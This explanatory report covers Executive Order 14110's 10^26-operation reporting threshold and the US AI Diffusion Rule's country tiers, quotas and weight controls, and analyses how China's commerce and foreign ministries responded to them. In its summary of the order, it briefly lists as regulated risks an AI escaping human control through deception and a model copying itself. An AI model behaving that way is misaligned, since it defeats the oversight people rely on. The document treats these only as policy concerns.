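# Chinese Official and Expert Reactions to US Compute Thresholds and the AI Diffusion Rule

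## What the two American rules required

Executive Order 14110 and the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion were US measures that regulated artificial intelligence based on computing power. President Joe Biden signed the executive order in October 2023. It required developers to inform the government about AI models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The Commerce Department issued the Framework, usually called the Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, a week before Biden left office. It sorted countries into three groups with different access to advanced AI chips and put China in the group with the least access. Neither measure is in force today. The Commerce Department stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule two days before most companies had to comply with it.

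The two American measures put very different duties on different people. Their texts therefore help determine whether a common summary of the Chinese reaction is right, namely that Beijing read both measures as fixing a permanent American hierarchy in computing power.

### Compute, chips and weights

An AI model is a very long series of mathematical operations that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the official text of the Diffusion Rule, describes how developers build one. They first design the model's structure and write it as computer code. At that stage its outputs are mostly meaningless. They then train it by feeding in large quantities of data. During training, an algorithm checks the outputs and gradually adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers,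 called model weights, until the outputs improve.

The weights are the part of a model most worth stealing. They are the product of the whole expensive training process and fit in a file that anyone with access can copy, whereas a model's structure and supporting code are often public, or at least easier to reverse-engineer than new weights are to train. Some developers keep their weights private ("closed" weights) and let customers use the model only through an app or a programming interface. Others publish them ("open" weights), so anyone can download and run the model.

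Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI system. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations used in training, not the number per second. A common approximation is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. By that formula, a model with a trillion weights reaches 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens.

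No ordinary computer could finish such a job, so developers link thousands of specialised chips into a cluster. Nvidia's H100 was the standard example of these chips when the two measures appeared. Both measures therefore count operations and chips. A regulator can't easily measure how dangerous a model is, but can estimate how much arithmetic went into training it. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a law firm's guide to the Diffusion Rule, quotes the government's view that training compute is "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance.

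### Executive Order 14110: a duty to report

Section 4.2 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order defines such a model as one that is broadly trained, has at least tens of billions of weights, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Its three examples of these tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception.

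These companies owed the government information on a continuing basis about:

- their current and planned training, and the physical and digital security around it;
- who owned and held the weights, and how the holder protected them;
- the results of "red-team" tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, along with any steps the company took in response.

Until the government wrote guidance on testing models for specific dangers, companies had to report any such tests they had done. These dangers included biological weapons, software exploits and the possibility that a model could copy itself.

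A developer may not know whether a model has dangerous abilities until the model exists. The number of operations used in training is easier to check, and the order based its thresholds on that. The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them regularly. The two thresholds applied only until the Secretary first defined those conditions.

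Companies, individuals and organisations that acquired, built or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and total computing power, whether or not they trained models. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in machines that shared one data centre and a fast network. At that speed, a cluster would complete 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under twelve days.

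Section 4.2 also covered foreigners who used American cloud services, which rent out computers over the internet. For these provisions the White House relied on emergency powers against malicious foreign hackers, not on the Defense Production Act. The order told the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring American cloud firms to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The order did not itself require cloud firms to report anyone. Under the proposed regulations, a report would give at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. For the time being, a model counted if it both needed more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster above the 10^20 threshold. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have to pass on the same information, and a further set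 of proposed rules would require them to verify customers' names, addresses, means of payment and internet addresses.

Section 4.2 required developers above the compute threshold to report to the government, but they could train, sell or publish a model without permission. The closest thing to a prohibition was in the planned cloud regulations, which would have made American providers cut off a foreign reseller that refused to report. Section 4.2 names no country, so a Chinese laboratory renting American servers for a very large training run would have appeared in the government's records just as a French one would.

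### The Diffusion Rule: three groups of countries

Export controls are rules that require a government licence before listed goods, software or technology go abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces most of them. BIS began restricting advanced chip sales to China in October 2022 and expanded the restrictions in 2023 and 2024. The Diffusion Rule extended the licence requirement for the most advanced AI chips worldwide, with exceptions based on where the buyer came from.

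The rule identifies its groups by list. Gibson Dunn and others number them Tier 1, Tier 2 and Tier 3.

The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 close partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS said it chose partners whose governments had measures against the diversion of advanced technology and whose local environments encouraged firms to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests.

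The bottom tier includes Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo. Gibson Dunn lists more than twenty, including China (with Hong Kong), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela. Every other country is in the middle tier, so it includes Israel, Singapore and several members of NATO and the European Union as well as countries that American officials regard as likely routes for smuggling.

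| | Partners (top tier) | Everyone else (middle tier) | Arms-embargoed countries and Macau (bottom tier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | Usually free of a licence once the buyer certifies compliance | Approval likely up to a national quota, then a policy of denial | Presumption of denial at any quantity |
| Closed weights above the compute line | Usually free of a licence | Presumption of denial for local firms; partner-country firms may store weights in secure facilities | Presumption of denial |

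A "presumption of denial" means that officials start from a refusal and the applicant has to talk them out of it.

A company's tier depends on where its parent is headquartered as well as on its own location. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archive copy of the regulation's operative text, repeats the condition that an exception does not apply if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in an excluded country. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Germany therefore could not buy chips as a German company.

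The rule changed very little for chip sales to China itself. BIS wrote that it was making no changes to the strict rules already in place for the bottom tier. The changes that affected China applied to sales and rentals in other countries. BIS cited reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries, and worldwide licensing let officials see sales in the places where that happened. Buyers using the partner exception had to certify that they would not rent out the chips to companies from outside the partner group for training the most advanced controlled models. Gibson Dunn describes this as an attempt to close a loophole that had troubled BIS for years, in which Chinese companies went abroad to rent the computing power they couldn't import.

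The rule also applied to chips that never entered the United States. Under what BIS calls a foreign direct product rule, an item made abroad falls under American export law if it was made with certain American technology, software or equipment. BIS had applied this to advanced chips bound for certain countries, and the Diffusion Rule changed the destination to "worldwide". A chip made in Taiwan and sold to a buyer in Brazil could therefore need a licence from Washington. Lawyers call this extraterritorial jurisdiction, though Chinese statements often use the phrase "long-arm jurisdiction".

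### Quotas and exceptions

Each middle-tier country had a quota of 790 million "total processing performance" (TPP) for 2025 to 2027. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the quota was equivalent to roughly 50,000 H100s. BIS would presume in favour of applications below the quota, and its policy was to deny those above it. Chips imported before 2025 did not count towards the quota, and a government that gave Washington security assurances could have its quota raised by up to 100 per cent.

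The same quota applied to every country in the tier, whatever its size. It was also less of a ceiling than it looks, because the rule let several kinds of shipment pass outside it:

- A low-volume exception let a single company outside the bottom tier receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.
- A manufacturing exception covered chips that private firms needed in order to develop, produce or store other chips and equipment. They could not use them to train AI models.
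- "Universal" validated status let approved companies from the top tier build data centres almost anywhere outside the bottom tier. They had to keep at least 75 per cent of their AI computing power in the top tier and could place no more than 7 per cent in any other single country. American companies had to keep at least half of theirs at home.
- "National" validated status let approved companies from the top or middle tier build in one named country, up to a separate limit per company that started at 633 million TPP in early 2025 and rose to 5,064 million in 2027.

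BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* gives an example of how country quotas and validated status fit together. While a company has no validated status, every chip it imports under licence counts against its host country's quota. Once the company gains national status, it has its own allocation, and its later imports no longer count against the country's quota. A middle-tier country with several approved companies could therefore import many times its nominal quota of 50,000 chips.

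Some of the conditions for approval concerned China directly. According to the operative text at AGORA, an applicant had to show that it no longer depended on advanced AI chips or advanced networking equipment from companies with headquarters in China or elsewhere in the bottom tier. It could have no ties to military and intelligence users that American export law restricts, and it had to report joint ventures with Chinese companies and all but very small Chinese shareholdings. National status also required an arrangement between the host government and Washington. A data-centre company in Malaysia, for example, could buy a modest number of American chips fairly easily, but for a very large order it had to remove Chinese hardware from its supply chain. Gibson Dunn read the security conditions as an incentive for middle-tier countries to align their technology with the United States over the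 long run.

### The licence for closed weights

American export controls on AI had dealt mainly with chips and the machines that make them until the Diffusion Rule extended them to models. *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release accompanying the rule, describes the new control as "initially" covering closed weights from training runs of 10^26 operations or more. Sending such weights to another country required a licence. Companies from top-tier countries could use an exception to store their weights in middle-tier countries if the facility met security standards, but they could not store them in China or any other bottom-tier country.

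The Diffusion Rule reused the executive order's threshold of 10^26 operations for a different purpose. Under the October 2023 order, a developer whose model crossed the threshold had to report it to the government but did not need approval to continue. Under the January 2025 rule, the owner of a closed model above the threshold needed a license, or an exception, before exporting its weights. BIS could refuse the license, and would do so by default for a company from outside the top tier.

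The control on weights also had a foreign direct product rule, which covered closed models above the threshold if anyone trained them abroad on chips subject to American export law. Read literally, the rule would have required a Chinese company that trained a large enough closed model in Singapore on Nvidia chips to get an American licence before sending its own weights home to China. Gibson Dunn called the scope "breathtaking" and doubted that BIS could enforce the rule. The firm found it unclear how developers outside the United States would even learn of the rule, or whether they would comply.

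The AI Diffusion Rule did not control the weights of any published model, regardless of how much compute was used to train it, and its security guidelines end with a statement that nothing in them prevents the intentional publication of weights, data or code. A developer could therefore lawfully publish weights that people in China could download, even if it could not lawfully have sent the same weights privately to a customer there.

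BIS also exempted closed models that were weaker than the best open one, even if their training had passed 10^26 operations. It set the cutoff at the amount of compute needed to train a model that matched the most advanced published model on widely used benchmarks, and did not control closed models trained with less. The effective threshold would therefore have risen whenever someone released a better open model. The operative text does not limit this to American releases, so a strong open model from a Chinese laboratory could have loosened the American control on closed ones.

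Ordinary use of AI stayed outside the rule too. BIS placed no new restriction on access to models through apps and programming interfaces.

### What 10^26 operations meant in chips

The compute threshold and the quotas use different units, but one can be roughly converted into the other. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 9.9×10^14 operations per second on the 16-bit numbers common in AI training. Chips in a large cluster spend part of their time waiting for data, so 4×10^14 useful operations per second, about 40 per cent of the peak, is a reasonable guess. At that rate, one H100 completes about 3.5×10^21 operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), so reaching 10^26 in that time takes about 29,000 H100s.

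The number of chips depends on the guess about efficiency. The run needs about 39,000 chips at 30 per cent of peak and about 23,000 at 50 per cent. Reaching the executive order's lower threshold for biological models in the same 100 days takes only about 29 chips, which a university department could afford.

The same assumptions show how long each allocation in the Diffusion Rule would take to reach 10^26 operations if its owner ran all the chips as one cluster:

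| Allocation | TPP | Approximate H100s | Days to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exception, one company, one year's allowance | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| National validated company, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | 72 |
| Middle-tier country quota, 2025–27 | 790 million | 50,000 | 58 |
| National validated company, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 | 9 |

The country figure is the most artificial of these because it assumes that a government or a single firm gathers three years of national imports in one place, when in practice many buyers would share them. Still, it shows that the quota alone did not prevent a 10^26 training run in a middle-tier country, since a developer with fewer chips can reach the same total by training for longer. BIS also tied the allocations for national validated companies to a benchmark that would rise over time, setting them about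 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need.

Validated companies also needed permission from BIS to train a controlled closed model outside the top tier. Without it, a company in the middle tier could not start the training run even if it owned enough hardware.

### Dates

- October 30, 2023: President Biden signed Executive Order 14110.
- January 13, 2025: BIS released the Diffusion Rule, which took effect the same day. Most duties had a compliance date of May 15, 2025, and some security standards January 15, 2026.
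- January 20, 2025: President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110.
- May 13, 2025: The Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and planned to rescind it.
- March 13, 2026: The department withdrew a planned new rule on AI chip exports, as Freifeld (2026), in *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*, reported for Reuters.
- May 12, 2026: The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, issued a legal decision on the 2025 announcement. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, because the department had not completed the process of rescinding it.
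- November 19, 2026: A new BIS rule took effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes it as restoring the earlier licence requirements by country group and adding Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for companies that have American headquarters.
- December 2, 2026: Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter, reported that BIS had formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, and described the same five-country exemption.

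## The Chinese ministries' objection to the country tiers

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Foreign Ministry condemned the Diffusion Rule within about a day of its release, but only the Foreign Ministry objected to the country tiers. MOFCOM, which runs trade policy and China's own export controls, issued its statement on January 13, 2025 and treated the rule as a trade measure. Asked about the rule at the next day's press briefing, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused the United States of ranking countries to stay dominant. Neither ministry mentioned the 10^26-operation threshold that helped determine which closed models needed a licence.

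### MOFCOM's case: trade

MOFCOM first said that the rule tightened controls on AI chips and "model parameters", extended extraterritorial jurisdiction, and hindered third parties' normal trade with China, according to the state news agency Xinhua's English report, *China firmly opposes US restrictions on AI exports* (2025). It also argued that Washington had stretched the idea of national security, broken multilateral trade rules and hurt businesses everywhere, including American ones. These complaints rest on different premises, and some are much stronger than others.

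The complaint about national security assumes that a government should restrict only goods and buyers with a real military connection. By that standard the Diffusion Rule looks excessive, because it required licences for chip sales worldwide and set quotas for several NATO members, which the United States is bound by treaty to defend. But BIS worried about diversion to Chinese companies through third countries, and if that happens often enough, licensing sales to harmless buyers does serve a security purpose. MOFCOM did not discuss diversion, so it did not answer the main American reason for worldwide licensing.

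MOFCOM had a stronger objection about third parties. Washington was using the security conditions on very large orders to influence what foreign companies, such as a Malaysian data-centre company, bought from China in exchange for access to US products. One reply is that a seller may choose its customers and set its terms. This is a reasonable defence of controls on goods leaving the United States, but it is less convincing for sales between two foreign companies, which the rule also covered.

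MOFCOM has made a similar claim itself, though. When it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, it also threatened legal action against anyone in any country who passed the Chinese materials on to American buyers.

MOFCOM called the rule a "blatant violation" of multilateral trade rules but did not name an agreement. It probably meant the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the World Trade Organization's main treaty on goods. Under Article I, a member that gives an advantage to exports bound for one country must give the same advantage to like products bound for every other member. Article XI prohibits members from limiting exports through quotas or licences, with some exceptions. The rule waives most licences for 18 partners and sets quotas for most other countries, which seems to conflict with both articles.

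The American defence would be Article XXI, which lets a member take action that it considers necessary for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including an emergency in international relations. The United States has long held that each member judges this for itself. A WTO panel rejected that view in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, and ruled that panels can check whether the circumstances exist. So MOFCOM had a respectable legal argument but little chance of a final ruling, because the WTO's appeals body had lacked enough members to hear cases since December 2019.

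It is odd for a Chinese ministry to object that the rule hurt American firms. MOFCOM pointed out that American technology companies and trade associations had called the measures hasty and excessive. Their economic premise is plausible, since a supplier that faces quotas in most of its export markets will probably sell less. But Chinese suppliers might have picked up the lost sales. *China firmly opposes US new AI export control rules* (2025), a report in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, presented the MOFCOM statement alongside an Oracle executive's warning that the rule would hand most of the world market to Chinese competitors. If the executive was right, China stood to gain from a rule that MOFCOM opposed. MOFCOM's argument, made a week before a new US president took office, makes more sense as an appeal to American opinion than as a description of Chinese losses.

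MOFCOM also described the control on models too broadly. It used the term "parameters," another word for weights, without limiting it to any kind of model. The Bureau of Industry and Security had announced a control on only "certain closed" weights. A MOFCOM website later carried a more exact Chinese translation of the rule, *人工智能扩散框架* (2025), by CCID, a government research institute. The translation uses a Chinese term for "closed-weight" models and is dated May 19, 2025, six days after Washington announced that it would not enforce the rule.

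Some of MOFCOM's phrases reveal little about its view of this rule in particular, because Chinese officials use them for American sanctions and export controls generally. Nobody asked Guo about AI chips at his briefing earlier on January 13. When a Reuters reporter asked about American sanctions on a Chinese port operator that handled Russian oil, he accused Washington of "overstretching" national security and condemned "long-arm jurisdiction", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on January 13, 2025* (2025).

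The phrase "long-arm jurisdiction" also appears in the Global Times version of the MOFCOM statement and in *China Rebukes Biden Administration for New AI Export Controls*, by the Chinese technology news outlet TMTPost. Xinhua uses the more neutral "extraterritorial jurisdiction". The three accounts otherwise agree closely. MOFCOM does not mention tiers or developing countries in any of them, or suggest that the American restrictions would be permanent.

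### The Foreign Ministry's case: equality between countries

Guo began the January 14 answer by noting that MOFCOM had already responded, so the ministries were dividing the work more than disagreeing. The official English text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on January 14, 2025* (2025), repeats much of the trade case: the United States had overstretched national security, abused export controls and damaged businesses in many countries. It does not mention chips or model parameters. Guo was blunter than MOFCOM about motive, accusing Washington of acting "to maliciously suppress China".

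Guo also made an argument that MOFCOM had not, calling AI "humanity's common asset" and saying it should not become a game for rich countries and wealthy people or create another development divide. Guo said the United States had chosen to "split the world into tiers", based on how close each country's ties to Washington were, to maintain its supremacy, and that its real purpose was to deprive developing countries, including China, of the right to make their own progress.

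Taken literally, the argument depends on AI belonging to everyone, which is hard to defend as law. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives the deep seabed a similar status, but no treaty does this for AI chips, which private companies design and sell. Guo's case is stronger as a claim about equal treatment, which is compatible with American companies owning their chips. If AI will matter to a country's growth roughly as electricity did, and a few American companies control the best hardware, then a government that rations this hardware by political closeness has power over how fast other countries develop. Those countries never agreed to give it that power.

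Guo's "right to develop" is language that many developing countries have supported for decades and that the United States has never accepted. In 1986 the UN General Assembly adopted a Declaration on the Right to Development, which Guo did not cite. It describes development as a human right and asks states to cooperate in removing obstacles to it. The declaration is not binding, and the United States cast the only vote against it.

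Chinese diplomats had applied this language to AI before the Diffusion Rule, which gave Beijing an unusually good example for its existing complaint. In December 2024 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that AI was not a pie for a small group to divide. China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024) also reports his complaint that "discriminatory barriers" undermined the right of developing countries to use new technology on an equal footing. Xinhua's *China prevents sci-tech innovation from becoming game of rich nations* (2025) reports that a Chinese spokesperson was still repeating the line about a game for the rich in March 2025. In May, MOFCOM accused Washington of depriving other countries of a right to develop, in a dispute over Huawei's AI chips that Xinhua's *China calls U.S. attempt to ban Chinese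 chips "unilateral bullying and protectionism"* (2025) covered.

Guo did not call the hierarchy permanent. The closest phrase in the January 14 text is the one about maintaining supremacy, which attributes to Washington a wish to stay ahead. Washington could want that and still let the ranking change, and the rule itself let governments improve their position by giving security assurances. Guo also spoke of a new development divide and a new technological Cold War, which suggest something long-lasting but not that countries could never move between tiers. The common summary of the Chinese reaction is therefore well supported in describing a hierarchy, but neither of these two statements supports calling it permanent.

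### "Supremacy" or "hegemony"

Guo spoke in Chinese, and his answer appeared in more than one English version. *China voices opposition to US new export rules* (Mo, 2025) appeared in the state-owned China Daily about two and a half hours before the time stamp on the Foreign Ministry's transcript. The two versions differ most in the passage about tiers. Two days later, the ministry and Global Times also published different English versions of Guo's answer about a separate chip rule.

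| Briefing | Foreign Ministry's English | Chinese state media's English |
|---|---|---|
| January 14 | "supremacy" | "hegemony" |
| January 14 | "split the world into tiers" | "imposing hierarchy in the AI field" |
| January 14 | access for "close" countries, none for "the rest" | ranking by "proximity with Washington" |
| January 14 | "roadblock strategy" | "obstacle strategy" |
| January 16 | "economic coercion and bullying" | "economic coercion and hegemonic bullying" |
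| January 16 | "boosting its own strengths" | "achieve self-reliance" |

Guo very probably used *baquan*, a standard term in Chinese criticism of American power that is usually translated as "hegemony." "Hegemony" implies domination through pressure, while "supremacy" can mean either that or simply being the best at something. The ministry's translators twice chose "supremacy," the milder word, so a reader who saw only their transcripts would miss how closely Guo was following a familiar line about American hegemony.

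"Tiers" and "hierarchy" are closer in meaning. American lawyers also called the rule's country groups tiers, so the ministry's English sounds like a description of the regulation, while "imposing hierarchy" sounds like a charge against the people who wrote it. Quotations of Beijing objecting to an American "hierarchy" rely on Mo's version, since the word does not appear in the official one.

The difference over access matters more because it changes a factual claim. According to the official English version, the United States grants access to close countries and bars "the rest". This is wrong for most of the world, because countries in the middle tier had quotas. Mo's version accurately describes countries as ranked by closeness and does not claim that everyone outside the favoured group faced a ban.

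Chinese readers could easily have found accurate accounts of the tiers at the time. Global Times relayed a Reuters summary saying that some 120 countries faced caps, while China, Russia and Iran were barred. A digest of foreign research from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, CISS (2025), also reported that the second tier had export quotas and that the United States had almost entirely barred exports to the third.

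### The developing countries in the middle tier

Guo claimed to be defending developing countries, and the membership lists partly support this claim. All 18 partners in the top tier are high-income economies, and India, Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and nearly every other large developing country fell outside it. But so did Switzerland, Singapore, Israel and the Gulf monarchies, so Washington was not sorting countries by wealth. Guo's remark about closeness describes the lists better than his remark about a game for the rich.

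Middle-tier countries had much better access to chips than China did. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so a full national quota of about 50,000 H100s would need 35 megawatts for the chips alone, and perhaps twice that with servers and cooling. Few low-income countries were likely to build AI data centres on that scale before 2028, so the quota would have prevented little that they could otherwise afford.

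The quota was a more serious limit for large countries with big plans. Because it ignored population, it came to about one H100 for every 29,000 people in India and one for every 120 in Singapore. India had ways to get more than that, but Ireland, with about five million people, was not subject to a quota. On these numbers, the development argument is stronger for India than for the poorest countries.

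The rule was stricter about closed weights. Local firms in middle-tier countries faced the same presumption of denial as Chinese firms, so the official English phrase about barring "the rest" is close to correct for these weights.

Guo's phrase about countries making "their own" progress suggests a better version of the complaint. An American cloud company could build across most of the middle tier with one authorisation, while a local company could build at scale only if its government reached an arrangement with Washington. The rule therefore gave a country like Indonesia several ways to get computing power but made it easier to rent that power from American companies than to own it. A government that wants its own AI industry could reasonably object to that, even if the country had plenty of chips.

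None of this establishes that Washington's "real purpose" was to hold poor countries back. American officials openly said they wanted to keep the lead in AI. CISS summarised an article in which Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thought the framework would keep the most advanced AI concentrated in the United States and draw in "swing states" such as the United Arab Emirates, which also worked with China. That supports Guo's point about supremacy. But a government trying to win over swing states has a reason to offer them chips, and the larger quotas for cooperative governments fit that aim better than a plan to deprive developing countries of technology.

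Guo's phrase "developing countries, including China" also grouped together two very different situations. China faced a near-total ban on advanced chips, while Brazil had a quota. A few other developing countries, including Syria and Venezuela, shared China's position, but most did not. At the same briefing, Guo described China as both the world's second largest economy and the biggest developing country. Both descriptions are common, and the second let Guo present a ban on China as harm to the whole developing world.

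Guo offered little evidence that other developing countries agreed. In the answer, Guo referred to concern "from various quarters" but identified only American technology companies and industry associations as critics. Guo later had better evidence of support for the general principle. In December 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted, for the fourth time, a Chinese resolution on the peaceful use of technology. Sputnik's *中国外交部：滥用出口管制、构筑"科技铁幕"不得人心* (2026) reports that Guo presented the resolution as a demand of developing countries. Support for it is still weak evidence of what Brazil or Kenya thought of a quota in January 2025.

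### The chip foundry rule and the promised measures

On January 15 the Commerce Department issued another rule, this time on foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. Foundries such as Taiwan's TSMC had to check their customers more carefully, so that advanced chips did not reach China through intermediaries. The department also blacklisted 16 Chinese companies, according to Li (2025) in TMTPost. Guo warned the same day that American efforts to keep advanced chips from China would backfire and benefit nobody.

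When asked about the foundry rule on January 16, Guo responded to the whole "recent flurry" of American restrictions. According to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on January 16, 2025* (2025), China had lodged strong protests with the United States. Guo called the American conduct economic coercion and said no sanction would stop China's development. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams US' intensified restrictions on advanced chips* (2025) gives the last point a slightly different emphasis, describing China as resolved to achieve "self-reliance".

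The January 16 answer did not mention tiers, the rights of developing countries or AI as a common asset. Those arguments would have been less relevant to the foundry rule, which tightened checks on chips that might reach China but did not rank other countries. Their absence is good evidence that Guo had aimed the equality argument at the Diffusion Rule's structure two days earlier, whereas the lines about national security and market rules could be used against almost any American restriction.

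Guo's two answers are also in some tension. On January 14 Guo accused the United States of depriving China of the right to progress, and on January 16 said that no American suppression could stop that progress. The two positions are consistent if the attempt is wrong even when it fails. But the more confident Beijing was that the controls would fail in China, the more its complaint of deprivation had to depend on the harm to countries less able to build their own chips.

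Both ministries promised to act, but neither said how or when. MOFCOM spoke of "necessary measures" to safeguard China's rights and interests, and Guo spoke of "firm measures" on January 14 and "resolute measures" on January 16.

China took trade action against the United States that week. Geopolitechs' *China takes intensive countermeasures*, a post in a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, lists recent American measures and then describes a series of Chinese responses. The Diffusion Rule comes first in the list, which also includes the foundry rule, the blacklisting of 25 Chinese companies in two batches, an import ban on Chinese electric vehicles and electronic components for them, and new listings under a law against forced labour. Because there were so many American measures in one week, the timing cannot show which of them prompted a given Chinese response.

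The official grounds for China's countermeasures did not concern the Diffusion Rule either. On January 16, MOFCOM announced that it would look into American exports of legacy chips, the older and simpler kinds used in cars and household appliances. Song (2025), in *China to probe US exports of legacy chips*, reports that MOFCOM cited Chinese companies' complaints about unfair American subsidies to chipmakers. Those complaints were about cheap American chips arriving in China, while the Diffusion Rule restricted China's access to advanced chips. Beijing may well have timed the review as a reply to the week's restrictions, but it did not officially tie the review, or any other countermeasure, to the country tiers. It had reasons to wait, since most of the rule's duties would not begin until May 15 and a new American president would take office four days after the announcement.

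## How China responded to the 10^26 reporting threshold

The Foreign Ministry's briefing transcripts for the two and a half weeks after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 contain no comment on the order or its 10^26 threshold. Press reports of the Commerce Ministry's briefings in those weeks contain none either. Chinese officials did criticise two later American measures that used compute thresholds. One would have required American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models, and the other limited American investment in Chinese AI.

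### The weeks after the signing

China's Foreign Ministry held a press briefing every weekday from October 30, 2023, the day the order was signed, through November 17. Neither the spokespeople nor the reporters mention the order in the English transcripts of these fifteen briefings, which run from *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin’s Regular Press Conference on October 30, 2023* (2023) to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 17, 2023* (2023).

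The October 30 briefing was almost certainly too early to address the reporting threshold, since mid-afternoon in Beijing is the middle of the night in Washington. Spokesperson Wang Wenbin took a question about AI that day, but it was about a new UN advisory body. He responded by promoting China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles that President Xi Jinping had introduced earlier that month. The initiative opposes using AI to hold back other countries' development, and the ministry said something similar about the Diffusion Rule more than a year later.

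That week MOFCOM attacked a different Biden executive order, the August 2023 order to limit American investment in Chinese chips, quantum computing and AI. At the November 2 briefing, MOFCOM's spokesperson, Shu Jueting, said Washington was using national security as a pretext for decoupling, according to *China urges US not to 'decouple'* (Zhong, 2023). *China's Commerce Ministry Hopes US Won't Decouple From China* (Gao, 2023), a longer account, adds the familiar argument that the limits would also hurt American firms. Neither report mentions Executive Order 14110. The two orders are easy to confuse, and a Chinese official quoted that week on "Biden's executive order" was probably talking about the investment order.

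This silence is limited evidence. Spokespeople mostly answer the questions they get, and nobody asked about the threshold. The published transcripts are also incomplete. On November 16, 2023, a foreign ministry spokesperson condemned Biden for calling Xi a dictator, and the Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Weekly Update, November 17, 2023* (2023) notes that the ministry left the remarks out of its published record. MOFCOM often comments outside its briefings. It condemned the final investment rule in a separate statement on October 30, 2024, but the rule did not come up at its briefing the next day (China's Ministry of Commerce, *MOFCOM Regular Press Conference (October 31, 2024)*, 2024). The two ministries' silence also doesn't show how Chinese scholars, companies or newspapers viewed the order.

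The Foreign Ministry was not especially polite to Washington in the weeks around Xi's November 15 meeting with Biden in San Francisco, so politeness before the meeting is a weak explanation for Beijing's response. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on November 3, 2023* (2023) records that Wang called US sanctions on Chinese companies for supplying Russia economic coercion and bullying. At the November 17 briefing, Mao Ning was asked about a criminal investigation into an American toolmaker and told Washington to stop weaponising technology and trade.

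A simpler explanation is that the ministries had little to object to in the reporting duty. It applied to developers under American jurisdiction, so a Chinese laboratory training at home had nothing to report, and it did not stop anyone from selling a model to China. The threshold was also higher than the training compute of any model then in use. Outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, at roughly 2×10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. This explanation fits the facts, but no Chinese official has offered it.

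### Bletchley Park, the same week

On November 1 and 2, 2023, Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, who shared the stage at the opening session with US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. Two days before the summit, the order had directed her department to start collecting reports from developers.

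Gale and Xing (2023) report in *AI in spotlight as UK summit gets underway* that Wu said China was willing to communicate more on AI safety and help build an open, fair and effective international framework. The Chinese delegation also asked for developing countries to have a larger say in governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023).

China then joined the United States and more than two dozen other governments in signing the Bletchley Declaration. The newsletter AI Safety in China quotes the declaration's promise of an "internationally inclusive" network of research on the most advanced models. The declaration also encourages developers of those models to be open about how they measure and control dangerous capabilities. The American order had just required developers to report much the same information for models trained with more than 10^26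 operations.

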